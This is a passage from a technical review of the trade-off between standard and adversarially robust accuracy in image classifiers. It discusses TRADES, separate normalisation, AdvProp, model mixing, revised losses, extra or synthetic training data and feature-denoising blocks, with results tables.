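| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
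| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a much larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 gains more than 6 points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy lost, while raising it from 4 to 5 gains only a third of a point.

The identity doesn't imply a trade-off, although Zhang and colleagues say that these results verify their theory of one. The identity holds for every classifier, including a perfect one, for which both terms are zero. The table shows that one term grew as the other shrank for this network, dataset and training method. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

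Some evidence suggests that separating the two goals helped. With β = 1, a WideResNet-34-10 reached 88.64% standard and 49.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% and 47.04% under the same attack, so training with the older objective apparently lost some of both. But an ordinary WideResNet-34-10 reached 95.29% standard accuracy, 6.7 points higher than the robust network even at this low weight. Raising β to 6 increased robust accuracy to 56.61% and widened the gap in standard accuracy to 10.4 points.

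### Separate normalisation for attacked images

With TRADES, the same layers process both clean and adversarial images, which can cause problems in networks that use batch normalisation, a common technique for keeping a network's internal values in a stable range. For each channel, meaning the output of one convolutional filter, a normalisation layer subtracts the mean over the current batch of training images and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time there may be no batch, so the layer uses averages of these statistics saved during training.

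This works well when the images in a batch are alike. But suppose a channel averages 0 on unaltered images and 2 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 1, so the layer centres neither kind correctly. Xie and Yuille found that attacked images produced larger means and variances than unaltered ones in their ImageNet networks.

One experiment used ResNet-152 networks trained with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and tested with 2,000 steps of targeted PGD. When every training batch contained both unaltered images and attacked copies, robust accuracy was 20.9%. It rose when some of the unaltered images were removed, and reached 39.2% when all of them were. The network trained on mixed batches also kept losing accuracy as the attack took more steps, while the accuracy of the network trained only on attacked images levelled off.

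Xie and Yuille then went back to mixed batches but gave the network separate normalisation layers for unaltered and attacked images, while sharing all the convolutional filters. With the layers for unaltered images, the network reached 79.3% standard accuracy, compared with 78.9% for a network trained only on unaltered images. With the layers for attacked images, it reached 38.3% robust accuracy, less than one percentage point below the network trained only on attacked images.

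This weakens the simple version of the capacity argument. If robustness and accuracy competed for filters, learning both at once should have noticeably lowered at least one of these figures. The two paths might rely on partly different filters, since a normalisation layer can switch a channel off by learning a scale near zero. Even if they do, a ResNet-152 evidently has room for both sets. Size could still matter in other ways, as the same study's gains from extra depth suggest.

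But neither path is both robust and highly accurate. The path for attacked images has a standard accuracy of only 64.4%, 14.9 points below the other path's. To get the robustness of one path and the standard accuracy of the other, the user would have to know whether someone had attacked an image before choosing a path for it. A second network could try to detect attacks and make the choice, but the attacker could try to fool that network too. The experiment is therefore compatible even with the claim that no classifier can be both robust and accurate on this distribution.

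Xie and Yuille also tested how well filters learned on one kind of image work on the other. They took the network trained only on attacked images, which had 62.3% standard accuracy, and retrained just its normalisation layers on unaltered images. Standard accuracy rose to 73%. Nearly two thirds of the accuracy gap with ordinary training thus came from the normalisation layers and the rest from the filters, though adjusting the layers to unaltered images may well have reduced robustness. In the reverse test, they retrained the normalisation layers of an ordinarily trained network on attacked images, and its robust accuracy was still 0%. This fits the distinction Ilyas and colleagues draw between robust and non-robust features.

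Another experiment in the study is better evidence of what one classifier can do, because its network has only one path. The network uses group normalisation, which computes means and variances within each image, so other images in the batch don't affect them. Trained on mixed batches, it reached 67.5% standard and 39.0% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy was 5.2 points higher and its robust accuracy 0.2 points lower than those of the batch-normalised network trained only on attacked images. The two networks differ in both normalisation and training images, so either could be responsible for the gain. Standard accuracy was still 11.4 points lower than with ordinary training.

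Xie and Yuille raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%, with almost no change in standard accuracy, by making batch normalisation behave as it does at test time for the last 10 of 110 passes through the training data. During those passes, the layers used their saved averages. Some of the robustness that adversarial training had seemed unable to reach was therefore lost because batch normalisation behaved differently in training and at test time.

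It is unclear how much of this applies to the usual benchmarks, because the unusually large perturbation budget makes attacked images less like unaltered ones. Xie and Yuille found that with a smaller budget of 8/255, networks trained on mixed batches resisted strong attacks even with shared batch normalisation. They cite similar results by others on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

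### Attacked images that raise standard accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used the same separation in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* to pursue standard accuracy alone. Their method, AdvProp, trains on unaltered and attacked images with separate batch normalisation layers for each. It then discards the layers for attacked images, so at test time the network has the same size and structure as an ordinary one.

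The table gives standard accuracy on ImageNet for residual networks of four depths. Xie and colleagues generated the training attacks with five steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Attacked and unaltered images, shared normalisation | 73.5% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
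| Attacked and unaltered images, separate normalisation (AdvProp) | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

Adding attacked images lowered standard accuracy at every depth when normalisation was shared, but raised it at every depth when normalisation was separate. The loss in the middle row therefore comes from sharing normalisation between the two kinds of image, and learning from attacked images isn't harmful in itself. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports a gain of 0.8 points for a ResNet-50 in a separate implementation, twice the original figure.

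Xie and colleagues obtained their best results with EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks numbered by size from B0 upwards. AdvProp raised the standard accuracy of B7 from 84.5% to 85.2% and that of B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%, then a record for ImageNet without extra data. The gain was larger on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify, where the accuracy of B7 rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

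AdvProp doesn't give a robust network. During training, attacked images never pass through the normalisation layers that the final network keeps, and Xie and colleagues tested that network on unaltered, distorted and unusually hard photographs, but not under adversarial attack. The results do change the baseline for the accuracy gap, because standard training doesn't give the highest standard accuracy an architecture can reach with the same images. The gap would be up to about a percentage point wider if measured against an AdvProp network.

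The discarded path may be more relevant to the trade-off. Xie and colleagues found that, on unaltered images, it was 3.4 points less accurate than the main path in the small EfficientNet-B0 and 1.9 points less accurate in B7. In B7 it still reached 83.3%, only 1.2 points below standard training. Larger networks also tolerated stronger attacks better during training. B7 did best with the strongest attack in the main comparison, while B0 did better with the weakest. With shared normalisation, B7 still reached 85.1%, above standard training.

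So size seems to help a network handle both kinds of image together, even though a shortage of filters didn't explain the results on ResNet-152. If the discarded path of B7 were robust at 4/255, it would be a single classifier with an unusually small gap, but that is doubtful because it was trained with only five attack steps. In Xie and Yuille's experiment with separate normalisation, using 5 steps instead of 30 lowered robust accuracy by 7.1 points. Settling the question would require attacking that path with AutoAttack.

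### Two networks and one answer

The most complete separation is to train two networks, one for each goal, and combine their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, do this without any new training. For each class, they mix the probabilities from the two networks:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · standard network's probability + α · robust network's probability

The weight α is at least one half. Standard networks are often extremely confident when an attack has fooled them, so Bai and colleagues ignore the standard network's confidence and assign 100% to the class it predicts.

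Suppose α is 0.75 and an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the standard network gives "dog" 100%. The robust network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 20%. The mixture gives "cat" 0.75 × 60% = 45% and "dog" 0.75 × 20% + 25% = 40%, so it classifies the photograph correctly. Now suppose the photograph is an unaltered one of a dog, and the robust network gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 35%. The standard network correctly gives "dog" 100%, so the mixture gives "dog" about 51% and "cat" about 34%. In general, the mixture's top class can differ from the robust network's only when the robust network's top class leads its second by less than (1 − α)/α, which is one third here.

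The method works because robust networks tend to be confident when they are right, even under attack, and unsure when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in many published robust networks. To strengthen it, they transform the robust network's scores before mixing, which widens large leads and shrinks small ones. They choose the transformation's three adjustable numbers together with α to let the standard network correct as many mistakes as possible while preserving 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack (99% on ImageNet).

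For each dataset, they combined the most robust network on RobustBench with a strong standard network. The table gives the mixture's accuracy and the change, in percentage points, from the robust network alone. They measured robust accuracy with a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture.

| Dataset | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in standard accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
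|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.19% | 69.71% | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.08% | 41.80% | +7.9 | −0.9 |
| ImageNet | 81.48% | 58.50% | +2.6 | −1.1 |

An all-or-nothing answer from the standard network gives the attacker no gradient to follow, so Bai and colleagues designed attacks that get around this. Under the mixing rule, if the robust network stays correct by more than the required lead for every permitted change, the mixture is also correct, whatever the attacker does to the standard network. Attacks can only estimate how often that condition holds, but any doubt is then mainly about the robust network, which others have also tested.

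Unlike Xie and Yuille's two paths, the mixture is a single classifier that needs no information about whether an image has been attacked. Its results therefore show that the CIFAR-100 network lost nearly 8 points of standard accuracy for a gain of less than 1 point of robust accuracy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the standard networks had learned from extra data. The mixture's standard accuracy is also about 13 points below the best that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-100.

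Bai and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using WideResNet-34-10 networks trained with TRADES. They mixed a network trained with β = 0, which is standard training, with one trained with β = 6. Adjusting the mixture gave better combinations of standard and robust accuracy than training a single network with TRADES at intermediate values of β. To check whether the improvement came simply from using two networks, they trained a larger TRADES network with as many parameters as the mixture, and it did no better than the original. They suspect that the training schedule didn't suit the larger network, so this control is not conclusive. The comparison still supports the claim about methods, because a simple mixture of TRADES networks achieved combinations that TRADES itself did not.

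A plausible reason for the improvement is that any image the robust network misclassifies even when unaltered already counts as an error in robust accuracy, so using fragile patterns to label it can't lower that accuracy further. A classifier can take advantage of this if it can identify these images, and low confidence is a useful sign.

In the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and an attacker can fake any evidence from the weak features. The success of MixedNUTS therefore suggests that at least part of the accuracy loss on photographs isn't the kind their theorem describes, though the rest could be.

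### Revised training objectives

Another approach keeps one network and changes what training asks of it. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual robust loss contains a mistake. Let p(x) be the true probabilities of the labels for image x, and q(x) the network's. The usual loss and their replacement, which they call SCORE, measure different distances D:

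usual: E [ max D( p(x), q(x + δ) ) ]

SCORE: E [ max D( p(x + δ), q(x + δ) ) ]

Suppose a photograph shows a cat with probability 90%, and a permitted change blurs it, lowering the probability to 60%. The usual loss penalises a network that outputs 60% for the altered image, although that is the correct probability. A network that output the true probabilities for every image would reduce SCORE to zero but would not minimise the usual loss. Pang and colleagues conclude that the usual loss makes networks too smooth and that this is one of the main causes of the trade-off.

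The argument applies more to the training loss than to robustness as researchers test it. Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label stays the same within the budget, even if its probability changes. An attack then can't change the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer, so that classifier loses no accuracy under attack, by the ordinary definition. They accept that the two definitions give the same test results in this case. So they assume no conflict between accuracy and robustness in the distribution, and explain how a poor loss could create one. Where a permitted change does alter the most probable label, as in the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the two definitions give different results, and the dispute about the true label matters again.

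Nobody can compute SCORE for photographs, because the true probabilities for altered images are unknown. Pang and colleagues prove that if D obeys the triangle inequality, SCORE differs from the usual loss by no more than a constant. That constant is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over images. Minimising the usual loss with such a distance should therefore reduce SCORE too, at least until the loss falls to about that constant. After that, training can make the network smoother than the true probabilities, and they propose this as an explanation of overfitting in adversarial training. Cross-entropy loss and KL divergence don't obey the triangle inequality. Plain distances do, but training with them worked poorly, so Pang and colleagues used squared error, for which a similar bound holds.

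Over five runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using squared error in TRADES raised standard accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 49.14% to 49.44%. In ordinary adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy by a point and lowered standard accuracy by 0.3 points. With a million synthetic images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 88.10% standard accuracy and 61.51% robust accuracy, compared with 85.97% and 60.73% for an earlier network trained on the same images.

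The change of method did improve results, but that doesn't confirm the theory behind it. Squared error also changes how strongly the network learns from images it gets badly wrong, which could help for reasons unrelated to the theory. For the larger network, Pang and colleagues credit a low β as well as the new loss. When they lowered β from 6 to 2 with squared error and synthetic images, standard accuracy rose from 86.64% to 89.28%, while robust accuracy fell by only 0.65 points. They acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice and suggest that too little training data could cause it.

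Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, also object to training that treats every altered copy of an image as the same. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images near its decision boundary, defined as correctly labelled images that an attack could defeat with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attacks on these images during training, or leaving the images unaltered, barely affected the network's robustness, and a suitably weakened attack improved standard accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

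They think full-strength attacks on boundary images add nothing useful to training and only complicate the network's decision boundary. They propose that the network's internal values should change in proportion to the change in the image, as long as the label stays the same. To train for this, they attack two differently cropped or recoloured versions of an image and blend the results. Training then rewards the network if its output for the blend matches the same blend of its outputs for the two versions before the attack.

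Wang and colleagues report better combinations of standard and robust accuracy than 14 earlier methods, on three datasets and with three architectures. Their finding about boundary images also has a simpler explanation, similar to the one for MixedNUTS. If a tenth of the budget is enough to defeat the network on an image, the network will probably fail on similar images at the full budget, however it is trained. Training hard on such images then lowers standard accuracy and adds little robustness. On either explanation, adversarial training loses some standard accuracy needlessly because it attacks every image equally hard, which is a fault of the method.

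A third proposal separates the goals in the network's answers by giving every class a "dummy" partner. The network learns to put unaltered cats in "cat" and attacked cats in "dummy cat", so it no longer has to treat the two kinds of image alike. At test time, either answer counts as "cat". A stronger evaluation in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cut the measured robust accuracy of a leading version on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52% at 8/255. That is about 20 points below what Pang and colleagues measured under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with ordinary TRADES, so any standard accuracy the method preserves comes with much less robustness than first measured.

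## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

If a shortage of images causes the accuracy gap, the gap should shrink as the training set grows. Experiments have found that it can shrink or widen.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compare how many examples standard and robust learning need in a simple artificial distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d numbers:

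x = y · μ + noise

Here μ is a fixed list of d numbers with a typical size of 1. The noise is independent for each number and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The learner isn't given μ, so it estimates it by multiplying each training input by its label and averaging the results. To label a new input, it multiplies each number by the matching entry of the estimate, adds the products and takes the sign of the total.

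Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5 and every entry of μ is +1 or −1. If μ is estimated from a single example, the noise in each entry is five times as large as the signal. These errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up 10,000 products, so its standard accuracy is still above 99.9%. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 changes every number in the input in the direction that most reduces accuracy, so the errors no longer cancel and robust accuracy falls to nearly zero. Averaging ten examples cuts the noise in each entry to about 1.6 and raises robust accuracy above 99%.

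The difference grows with dimension. More of the noise cancels when there are more entries to add up, so one example is still enough for standard accuracy when σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). Robust accuracy requires the noise in each entry to be small, and averaging n examples only divides it by √n. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for robust learning at this noise level, provided the attack budget ε isn't tiny. Going from 10,000 entries to a million would take about ten times as many examples, while standard learning would still need one.

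No other learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learner has an expected robust accuracy of at most about 50%, which it could get by always giving the same answer. The learner's best estimate of each entry of μ is then smaller than ε, so the attacker can cancel it completely, and the learner can't use what remains.

More data removes the problem, because a classifier that uses the true μ is both accurate and robust. The theorem explains only why robust accuracy is low. In this distribution, averaging more examples improves both standard and robust accuracy, and a classifier can be robust without losing standard accuracy.

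How much data robust learning needs also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues study a second distribution, in which every number is +1 or −1 and rounding undoes the attack, as in Nakkiran's example. One training example is then enough for robust learning too. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

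Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the networks needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### A gap that opens and a gap that closes

Tsipras and colleagues measured how the standard accuracy of adversarially trained networks changes with the size of the training set. They used L2 budgets of up to 2.5 on MNIST, up to 320/255 on CIFAR-10, and 0.5 on Restricted ImageNet. With few training images, adversarial training gave higher standard accuracy than standard training, most clearly on MNIST. As the training sets grew, this advantage shrank and then became a disadvantage. On the full datasets, larger budgets led to lower standard accuracy.

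They explain the early benefit as data augmentation. When a network has few examples, it helps to train it to ignore small changes that don't affect the label. With many examples, the network needs this help less, and losing fragile patterns starts to reduce its accuracy. The curves are consistent with their theorem, which describes a conflict that persists with infinite data, but the curves end at the size of the real datasets and can't show what happens beyond that.

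Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained a small network, a WideResNet-40-2, on subsets of 1,250 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. With L-infinity budgets of up to 2/255, the accuracy gap shrank as the training set grew, and they suggest it would disappear with infinite data.

The gap can first widen and then close as training data increases. Raghunathan and colleagues describe concurrent theoretical work by Min and colleagues that found this pattern under a weak attack. In that work, the gap never closes under an attack strong enough to change the correct answer. The networks Tsipras and colleagues trained may have been in the range where more data widens the gap, and those Raghunathan and colleagues trained in the range where it closes the gap.

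The number of images can't be the only difference, since both studies went up to the full CIFAR-10 training set. They used different norms, budgets and networks, and Raghunathan and colleagues gave unaltered images half the weight in training. The budget is probably important, because in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the budget. Moving from 2/255 to the usual 8/255 would therefore multiply it by 16. If CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, 50,000 images at 8/255 would be equivalent to only about 3,000 at 2/255.

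The gap in percentage points can shrink just because both networks make fewer mistakes. With all 50,000 images and a budget of 2/255, adversarial training still raised the error rate by more than a third, from 5.4% to 7.3%. Raghunathan and colleagues also chose small budgets because their network was too small to fit images attacked with larger ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about a budget of 8/255.

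### A correctly labelled example that does harm

Raghunathan and colleagues use a small regression problem to show how robust training could lower standard accuracy even when a perfect predictor exists, which neither set of curves explains. In one version, the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with y = 1. Many linear rules fit this example. Standard training produces the one with the smallest coefficients, y = x₃, which omits x₁.

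Now add an altered copy of the example, (1, 1, 0), for which the true value of y is also 1. The rule with the smallest coefficients that fits both is

y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃

The coefficient of x₁ has moved closer to its true value of 1, but the coefficient of x₂ is now ½ when it should be 0. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero and variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The fit got worse even though the altered example had the right label and the true rule was available.

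Adding one more labeled example reverses this result. If the training set also contains (0, 1, 0) with y = 0, standard training still gives y = x₃ and an error of 1. When the altered example is included, only the true rule fits the data, so the error is zero.

Altered examples can raise the standard error because training keeps all the coefficients small regardless of how much each input varies, while a mistake in the coefficient of a widely varying input adds much more to the error. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, altered examples can't raise the standard error if the inputs all vary equally and independently, or if the examples cover every direction.

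In another example, the true function is a staircase. A standard curve fit to a few of its points is close to a straight line, which is roughly right everywhere. Adding altered copies of those points forces the curve to be flat around each point. The curve then stays flat beyond the last training point and misses all the later steps.

### Half a million unlabelled photographs

In the regression problem, it would help to know that x₂ varies more than x₁, and inputs without labels are enough to show that. Robust self-training uses such inputs in three steps:

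1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a robust network on both sets.

In the original regression problem, robust self-training fits one training example and its altered copy while staying as close as possible to the standard rule's predictions on unlabelled inputs. It produces the rule y = 0.91x₁ + 0.09x₂ + x₃, which has an error of 0.09, compared with 1 for standard training. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than standard training, and its robust error equals its standard error. In an earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), robust self-training removed most of the loss in the staircase problem.

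The method also worked on CIFAR-10 with small perturbations. At a perturbation size of 2/255, adversarial training lowered the standard accuracy of the WideResNet-40-2 from 94.63% to 92.69%. Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised standard accuracy to 95.15% and robust accuracy from 77.87% to 83.50%.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) collected those images for *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They searched 80 Million Tiny Images, the dataset from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, for photographs that a classifier assigned to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and excluded any close to a test image. The table shows Raghunathan and colleagues' results for the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, under PGD. They list 84.0% standard accuracy for TRADES, but Carmon and colleagues give 84.9%, which matches the original TRADES paper.

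| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

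With a PGD attack tuned to their own network, Carmon and colleagues measured 62.5% robust accuracy for the version with TRADES.

The fairest baseline for the last two rows is standard self-training, which used the same images. The accuracy gap from that baseline is 4.6 points for PGD and 6.7 points for TRADES. Without the extra images, the gaps were 7.9 and 10.3 points, so training on eleven times as many images removed about a third to two fifths of the gap. This estimate is rough because the figures for adversarial training without extra images match those published for slightly different networks, and because robust self-training with PGD gives half the weight to unaltered images, which probably helps standard accuracy by itself.

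Extra images aren't enough to improve standard accuracy without a suitable training objective. In robust consistency training, the network is trained only to give an unlabelled image the same label before and after an attack, whichever label that is. This method used the same 500,000 extra images as the others, but its standard accuracy was lower than that of TRADES without them.

True labels for the extra images add very little, however. Carmon and colleagues trained networks on SVHN with a perturbation budget of 4/255, starting with 73,000 labelled images. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised standard accuracy from 94.7% to 97.1% and robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. With the true labels, the figures were 97.5% and 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) tested the same idea at about the same time by hiding the labels of part of the training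 set.

The benefit of adding unlabelled photographs shrinks as their number grows. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues got about half the gain of all 500,000 photographs from the first 100,000, although they warn that tuning difficulties make the trend hard to judge. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that going from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.83 points of robust accuracy, and that going on to a million added nothing more. This is probably because the share of pictures that belong to CIFAR-10's classes falls as more are drawn from the collection.

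### Images from diffusion models

Training on generated images avoids the shortage of suitable photographs. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced an older diffusion model with a newer one that produces more realistic images in about 20 steps. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy rose by 4.58 points over the previous best on CIFAR-10 and by 8.03 points, to 42.67%, on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, so one would expect a larger gain there if data were the limiting factor.

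A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images is more robust than the one that Carmon and colleagues trained on 500,000 photographs, and its standard accuracy is also higher, at 92.44% compared with 89.7%. The two networks have the same architecture, but their training differed in more than the data.

Generated images may not count as more data. Wang and colleagues used no outside datasets, so their generator's information about the ten classes presumably came from CIFAR-10's own training images. A generator can't add facts about a class that are missing from its training images, although its design builds in assumptions about what pictures look like. If 20 million generated images help a classifier, the original 50,000 must have contained information that ordinary adversarial training failed to extract. The improvement is therefore partly evidence for the claim about methods.

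A recent result supports this. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations, in addition to any use of its images. This consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets, so a diffusion model can help even without supplying extra images.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws on the experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues and concludes that low-quality synthetic data limits the benefit of scaling.

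### How much data could be necessary

In the Gaussian distribution of Schmidt and colleagues, the amount of training data needed grows only with the square root of the dimension. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that it can grow exponentially. Each input in their distribution contains a string of +1s and −1s, plus one tiny number whose sign gives the label. The string also determines the label, but through an arbitrary table with a separate entry for each possible string.

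A standard classifier is always right because it uses the tiny number. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier must rely on the table, and it can learn each entry only from a training example containing the corresponding string. With 22 values there are about 4.2 million strings, so a training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its expected robust accuracy is below 51%. A perfect robust classifier exists, but finding it would take millions of examples. Nakkiran gives a similar example in which the difficulty is computing the function rather than learning it.

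Photographs are unlikely to be that arbitrary, so Prach and Lampert also measured the effect of data on real images. They used networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which are easy to certify, and measured the share of test images that the networks classified correctly with a proof of robustness. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 36/255, each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points to this share. They kept total computation the same, so the gain doesn't come from longer training. The share kept growing with up to a million synthetic images, but the growth slowed for networks of fixed size.

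At CIFAR-10's original training set size, the networks had enough capacity to fit the training images almost perfectly, with proofs of robustness, but they still did much worse on new images. One architecture reached either 93.2% standard accuracy with no proven robustness or 76.8% standard accuracy with 61.7% proven robust accuracy, depending only on the loss function.

Prach and Lampert then looked for a counterpart of the tiny number in real images. They removed the 512 directions in pixel space along which CIFAR-10 images vary most. This left only 2% of the variation, too little for a robust classifier to use, but an ordinary network trained on what was left still reached 85% standard accuracy.

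Their results for the opposite selection are more relevant to the accuracy gap. An ordinary network reached 91% with only the 512 most variable directions and 94% with all of them. The faint directions carry a lot of information, but most of it seems to be available elsewhere in the image too. Losing them would lower accuracy by about 3 points, far less than the 16-point gap between the two versions of the single architecture. The rest of the gap must have other sources, which could include fragile patterns within the more variable directions.

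### How much of the gap comes from too little data

A shortage of data probably explains a large part of the gap on CIFAR-10, perhaps more than half. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images is about 4 points less accurate than the network from standard self-training, whereas TRADES without extra images is more than 10 points less accurate than an ordinary network. Better training recipes produced some of this narrowing. Some of it may also support the claim that training methods contribute to the gap, because the synthetic images contain little new information.

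There is weaker evidence that a lack of data explains the whole loss of accuracy. Stutz and colleagues estimated that adversarial training needs 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of standard training, but their datasets were easy. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, robust self-training with eleven times as many images was 3.4 points less accurate than standard training on the original 50,000. Even 20 million synthetic images didn't close the gap, and current robust networks are still several points less accurate than the best standard ones.

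Overfitting is unlikely to explain the remaining errors, because the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues used to fit their curves saw each synthetic image only once. The errors could come from an imperfect generator, from a network that is too small or trained too briefly, or from the data distribution itself. They could also come from the training objective, because all these networks used TRADES with β = 5, which gives up standard accuracy for robustness.

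Separating these causes would require training the same network with and without attacks on identical sets of images, ranging from 50,000 to many millions, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Raghunathan and colleagues made roughly this comparison at two sizes, 50,000 and 550,000 images. The accuracy gap was smaller at the larger size, but two sizes aren't enough to tell whether it would close completely with more data.

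## Feature denoising and other changes of architecture

Adversarial training may lower a network's standard accuracy because the network's layers are poorly suited to the task, even if the data and the objective are adequate. Researchers test this by changing the layers while keeping the data and the training method the same. But new layers that raise standard accuracy after adversarial training might raise it just as much after ordinary training, which would leave the gap between the two unchanged. Measuring the gap requires training the new design both ways, which only some studies do.

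### How a small attack grows inside a network

A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly each filter responds at each position. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared the maps that an ordinary ResNet-50 computes for photographs and for attacked copies. In one example, the network labelled a digital clock "space heater" after the attack. A typical map from the middle of the network responds mainly to informative parts of the unaltered photograph, but for the attacked copy it also responds strongly in regions that contain nothing relevant.

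The attack could change each pixel value by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels. This limit doesn't apply inside the network, where each layer can amplify the changes it receives from the one before. In later layers, responses to the attack can overwhelm responses to what is actually in the image.

This evidence is visual. Xie and colleagues found it hard to compare the amount of noise in different networks, because adding a layer or changing the training method alters the scale of all the features. Their experiments can therefore show whether filtering the feature maps helps, but not how much of any improvement comes from removing noise.

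### The denoising block

The block begins with a filter. The best version uses non-local means, a technique from photo editing that replaces the value at each position with a weighted average over the whole map:

y(i) = (1/C) · Σ f(x(i), x(j)) · x(j), with the sum over all positions j

Here x(i) is the list of feature values at position i, with one value per channel, and y(i) is the filtered list. The weight f is larger for positions with similar features, and C keeps the result on a sensible scale. There are two ways to compute the weights:

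- The Gaussian version uses f = exp(θ(x(i)) · φ(x(j)) / √d), where θ and φ are learned linear functions and d is the number of channels. C is the sum of the weights. This is the same calculation as self-attention in transformers.
- The dot-product version multiplies x(i) and x(j) entry by entry and adds the products. C is the number of positions, and the filter has no parameters to learn.

If ten positions showed similar patches of fur and an attack shifted each response by a random amount, averaging the responses would reduce the shift to about a third. But an attacker who knows the filter can push all ten responses in the same direction, which averaging doesn't correct. Xie and colleagues therefore trained the blocks with the rest of the network, against attacks that take the filter into account.

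They also tried three simpler filters that use only a 3-by-3 neighbourhood. The bilateral filter computes the same kind of weighted average, the mean filter weights all nine positions equally, and the median filter takes the middle value in each channel.

Any of these filters can remove useful detail along with noise. The block therefore keeps the original map and adds the filtered one to it:

output = x + W · y

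W is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately. Adding the input back is called a residual connection. Training W determines how much weight the filtered features receive.

### A gain in both accuracies

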